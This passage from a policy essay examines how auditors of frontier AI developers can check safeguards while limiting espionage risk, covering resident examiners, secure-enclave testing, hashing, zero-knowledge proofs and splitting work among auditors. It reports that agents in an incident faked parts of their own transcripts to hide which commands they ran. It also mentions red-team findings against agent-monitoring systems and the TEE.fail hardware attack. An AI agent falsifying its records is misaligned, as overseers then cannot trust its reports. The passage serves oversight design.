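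A developer that hosts examiners can also watch them. If the examiners spend a morning reading about one safeguard, the developer's staff may guess the next question and tidy the relevant files. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues wanted to prevent developers from observing auditors' tests. But the developer's security team needs to see what examiners are doing to notice when someone has stolen an examiner's login. The developer could give the logs of examiners' activity to a few security staff and forbid them to share the contents with the teams under review.

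In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's test of OpenAI's system, published in October, also found some. The results helped the companies fix their defences, but each list of vulnerabilities was worth stealing until they did. It would be safest to leave such a list with the developer and have the intermediary record only the number of weaknesses, their severity and when the developer fixed them.

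### Resident examiners

Several American proposals would make the examiners permanent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would put teams of federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during a model's development. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The examiners would deal only with national security, including protecting the models against theft, and not with business decisions.

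The proposal doesn't specify what the examiners could copy or which agencies could read their reports. Intelligence agencies would help write the safety standards that the examiners enforce, so a foreign developer would have reason to fear that the United States would use the examinations for spying, as it used the UN inspections in Iraq. An American developer might worry more about ordinary leaks from a government office. Both concerns would be easier to address if the law required examiners to keep their working papers on the company's premises.

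Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has imagined a year with such a team at a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. The resident team has 10 to 12 people, led by an examiner-in-charge. They can read internal test results, reports of simulated attacks and records of who raised which concerns with whom. Because they are there every day, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two, and they ask why.

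The best argument for residents is that someone visiting for six days could not have noticed this. The familiar danger is that residents come to think like the company. The scheme would also need many of them. Unicorn is the twelfth company in it, so a team at each would mean between 120 and 144 people whom a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit, though each would know the secrets of only one developer.

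In ARI's scenario, a separate team tests the models themselves. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally, and the testers then have 30 days. They work in an isolated environment that the government controls, using questions Unicorn has never seen and without Unicorn's staff in the room. Each tester specialises in one danger, such as cyberattacks, and tests for it at every developer. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how well this would work, but it illustrates that a design with resident teams may still need some people who see material from every company.

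Examiners with legal authority would not depend on a developer's goodwill for access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. A developer could hardly refuse to let that regulator's examiners return. The auditors that six companies must hire by 31 December will not have comparable power, so their access will depend on their contracts.

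### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

Even an honest examiner on site sees the developer's secrets, and the developer may see the examiner's questions. Secure enclaves could keep both hidden. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read.

Suppose a developer has promised that its model will refuse to help with cyberattacks. The evaluator has 400 secret requests for such help, and the two sides agree that the model passes if it complies with no more than four. The test would run like this:

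1. The two sides write a short program that loads a model, sends it the requests, marks the answers and prints "pass" or "fail". Both read the code.
2. The developer starts the program in an enclave. The processor produces a signed statement, called an attestation, which contains a fingerprint of the program and shows that genuine protected hardware is running it.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The developer then sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the requests, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
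4. The program runs the test. The model complies with three requests, so the enclave prints "pass", signs the result and deletes everything else.

The evaluator never has the weights or the answers, and the developer cannot train the model to refuse the specific requests because it never sees them. A thief who broke into the intermediary would find only the 400 requests and a one-word result.

The evaluator can check much less this way, because nobody reads the answers. Nobody would notice if the model refused a request because it misunderstood it, or if the marking program missed a dangerous answer. The investigators at OpenAI relied heavily on tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, which would have been impossible with an enclave that printed one word. An enclave suits a question that both sides can define in advance. They can often do this the second time they test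 a known safeguard, but seldom the first. The evaluator also needs proof that the tested model is the one the developer later releases, so the program could print a fingerprint of the weights to compare with the released version.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has piloted this approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The pilot used a small public model and public questions in place of real secrets. It is evidence that the steps fit together, but only weak evidence that they would work for a frontier model, which needs many processors working at once. Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Phala Network, a company that sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Protecting dozens of chips and the links between them is harder, though Nvidia has designed its newer chips with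 that in mind.

The hardware has known weaknesses. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and could then forge attestations, including ones that covered Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks.

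If the test runs in the developer's own building, the developer has physical access to the machine and could in principle read the evaluator's questions or forge a pass. Moving the machine to a neutral data centre would prevent this, but it would also take the weights out of the developer's building and leave them protected only by the same imperfect hardware. Testing in the developer's building seems much the better risk to take. An evaluator can write new questions after a leak, and inspectors can make tampering difficult by putting seals and a camera on the machine, but a developer cannot replace stolen weights.

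### Fingerprints and proofs

Cryptography can protect some of the evidence without special hardware. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a developer finishes a safety test on 1 March and saves the 1,000 results in one file. It adds a long random number to the file, calculates the hash and sends the intermediary only the hash, a string of 64 characters. In June an examiner visits, reads the file and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the file since 1 March. The random number protects files whose contents are easy to guess. Without it, a thief who knew that a file contained only "pass" or "fail" could hash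 both words and see which matched, much as an attacker could have worked through every social security number in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

The developer can also reveal part of the file without showing the rest. It hashes each of the 1,000 results with its own random number. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left after ten rounds. The developer sends that final hash on 1 March. To prove later that a particular result was in the file, it shows the result, its random number and ten other hashes, from which the examiner can recalculate the final hash.

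This makes spot checks quite powerful. If the developer has hidden 50 failures among the 1,000 results and the examiner inspects 60 at random, or 6% of the file, the chance of missing every failure is about 4%. The examiner chooses the 60 after the developer has locked its records, so an advance copy of the list would be nearly useless, unlike the inspection lists that KPMG obtained.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer could prove that at least 990 of its 1,000 recorded results are "refused" without revealing any of them. Ordinary computers can handle a simple count like this.

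Hashing a model's weights and test records is practical in 2026, but proving that the model produced a particular answer takes far more computation, since the proof has to cover every step of the calculation. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At that rate, proofs for 400 answers would take 100 hours. If proving time grows in proportion to size, a model fifty times larger would need about seven months on the same equipment. Newer methods and more machines would shorten this, and a developer could prove ten answers chosen at random instead of all 400. But proving everything a model did in a full safety test is still not practical, and nobody appears to have publicly done it for a frontier model.

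These methods also cannot establish that a record was accurate to begin with. During the Hugging Face incident, agents faked parts of their own transcripts to make it look as though they had run different commands. The investigators found small fakes of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts. A hash taken that evening would have protected the false entries from later changes just as well as the true ones.

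Promises about how people behave are even harder to verify. If a developer promises that two employees will approve every copy of its weights, it can prove that each recorded copy carries two digital signatures, but not that each employee used their own key or that every copy was recorded. An examiner has to talk to the staff and look around the building to check those things.

### Dividing the work among auditors

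The remaining way to make each target smaller is to use several auditors. Giving each developer its own auditor, as in the worked example at the start, makes it much less likely that everything is stolen, but more likely that at least one theft occurs. Another option is to divide the work by kind of evidence, as ARI does with its specialist testers.

| Division of work | What one break-in could expose | What an auditor can compare |
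|---|---|---|
| One body sees everything | All the evidence on every developer | Everything |
| One auditor for each developer | All the evidence on one developer | Nothing across developers |
| One auditor for each kind of evidence | One kind of evidence on every developer | That kind, across developers |

Auditors who each see one kind of evidence may miss a developer's broken promise. One might find that a model's safeguard works well, while another finds that dozens of employees can turn safeguards off without permission. Neither would know that the tested safeguard was useless in practice. Somebody has to combine the findings, and would need at least a summary of each.

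Giving each developer a separate auditor also loses a valuable comparison between developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), one team assessed four developers over the same four weeks, so it could apply the same judgement to all of them. If four auditors had done the work and one developer had come out worst, nobody could have been sure whether its models were riskier or its auditor was stricter.

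Auditors could still partly compare their clients' results without sharing secrets. If each also tests the same public model, the differences between their scores for it show how much stricter one auditor is than another. If one gives the public model 70 and another gives it 82, much of a 12-point gap between their clients would reflect the difference between the auditors. This works for tests with scores but hardly at all for judgements about, say, whether managers take warnings seriously.

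A developer that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license auditors and each very large developer would have to retain one, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Licensing would set a minimum standard, but it would not by itself spread the espionage risk, since several developers could presumably choose the same firm. Assigning auditors by lot and limiting each to one or two developers would deal with both problems.

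The same bill would require developers to report serious safety incidents to a senior official at the department, so these reports would collect in one place no matter how many auditors there were. A plan to avoid a single target by dividing auditing work therefore also needs to account for where the auditors' and developers' reports end up.

### What examiners still take away

Every arrangement produces a verdict, and even a carefully edited verdict reveals something. The published report on the Hugging Face incident revealed to OpenAI's competitors that the company had an unreleased model it called "highly persistent" and had trained agents to work together in some cases. OpenAI had agreed to release this information. A bare "pass" reveals less, but its timing may show that a launch is near. An intermediary could publish its verdicts on fixed dates, such as four times a year, so that the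 timing reveals nothing.

Examiners also need notes, because a developer may challenge their findings months later. They can leave the notes in a locked room on the developer's premises, as chemical weapons inspectors do with some factory plans, and take away only a hash of them. If the developer later produced altered notes, the hash would not match. If the developer refused to open the room, the intermediary could not defend its findings, so the contract should let the intermediary treat a refusal as a failure to comply.

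Examiners remember what they see, even if the material never leaves the developer. The investigators at OpenAI read the private reasoning of an unreleased model and spoke at length to nine of the company's researchers. Hiding unrelated material, as the chemical weapons treaty allows, limits what an examiner learns, but the examiner still has to understand the safeguard being checked. An examiner who stays with a single developer for years can betray only that developer, but may start to see its bad habits as normal. Moving between developers makes an examiner a better judge of all of them, but also more useful to a spy.
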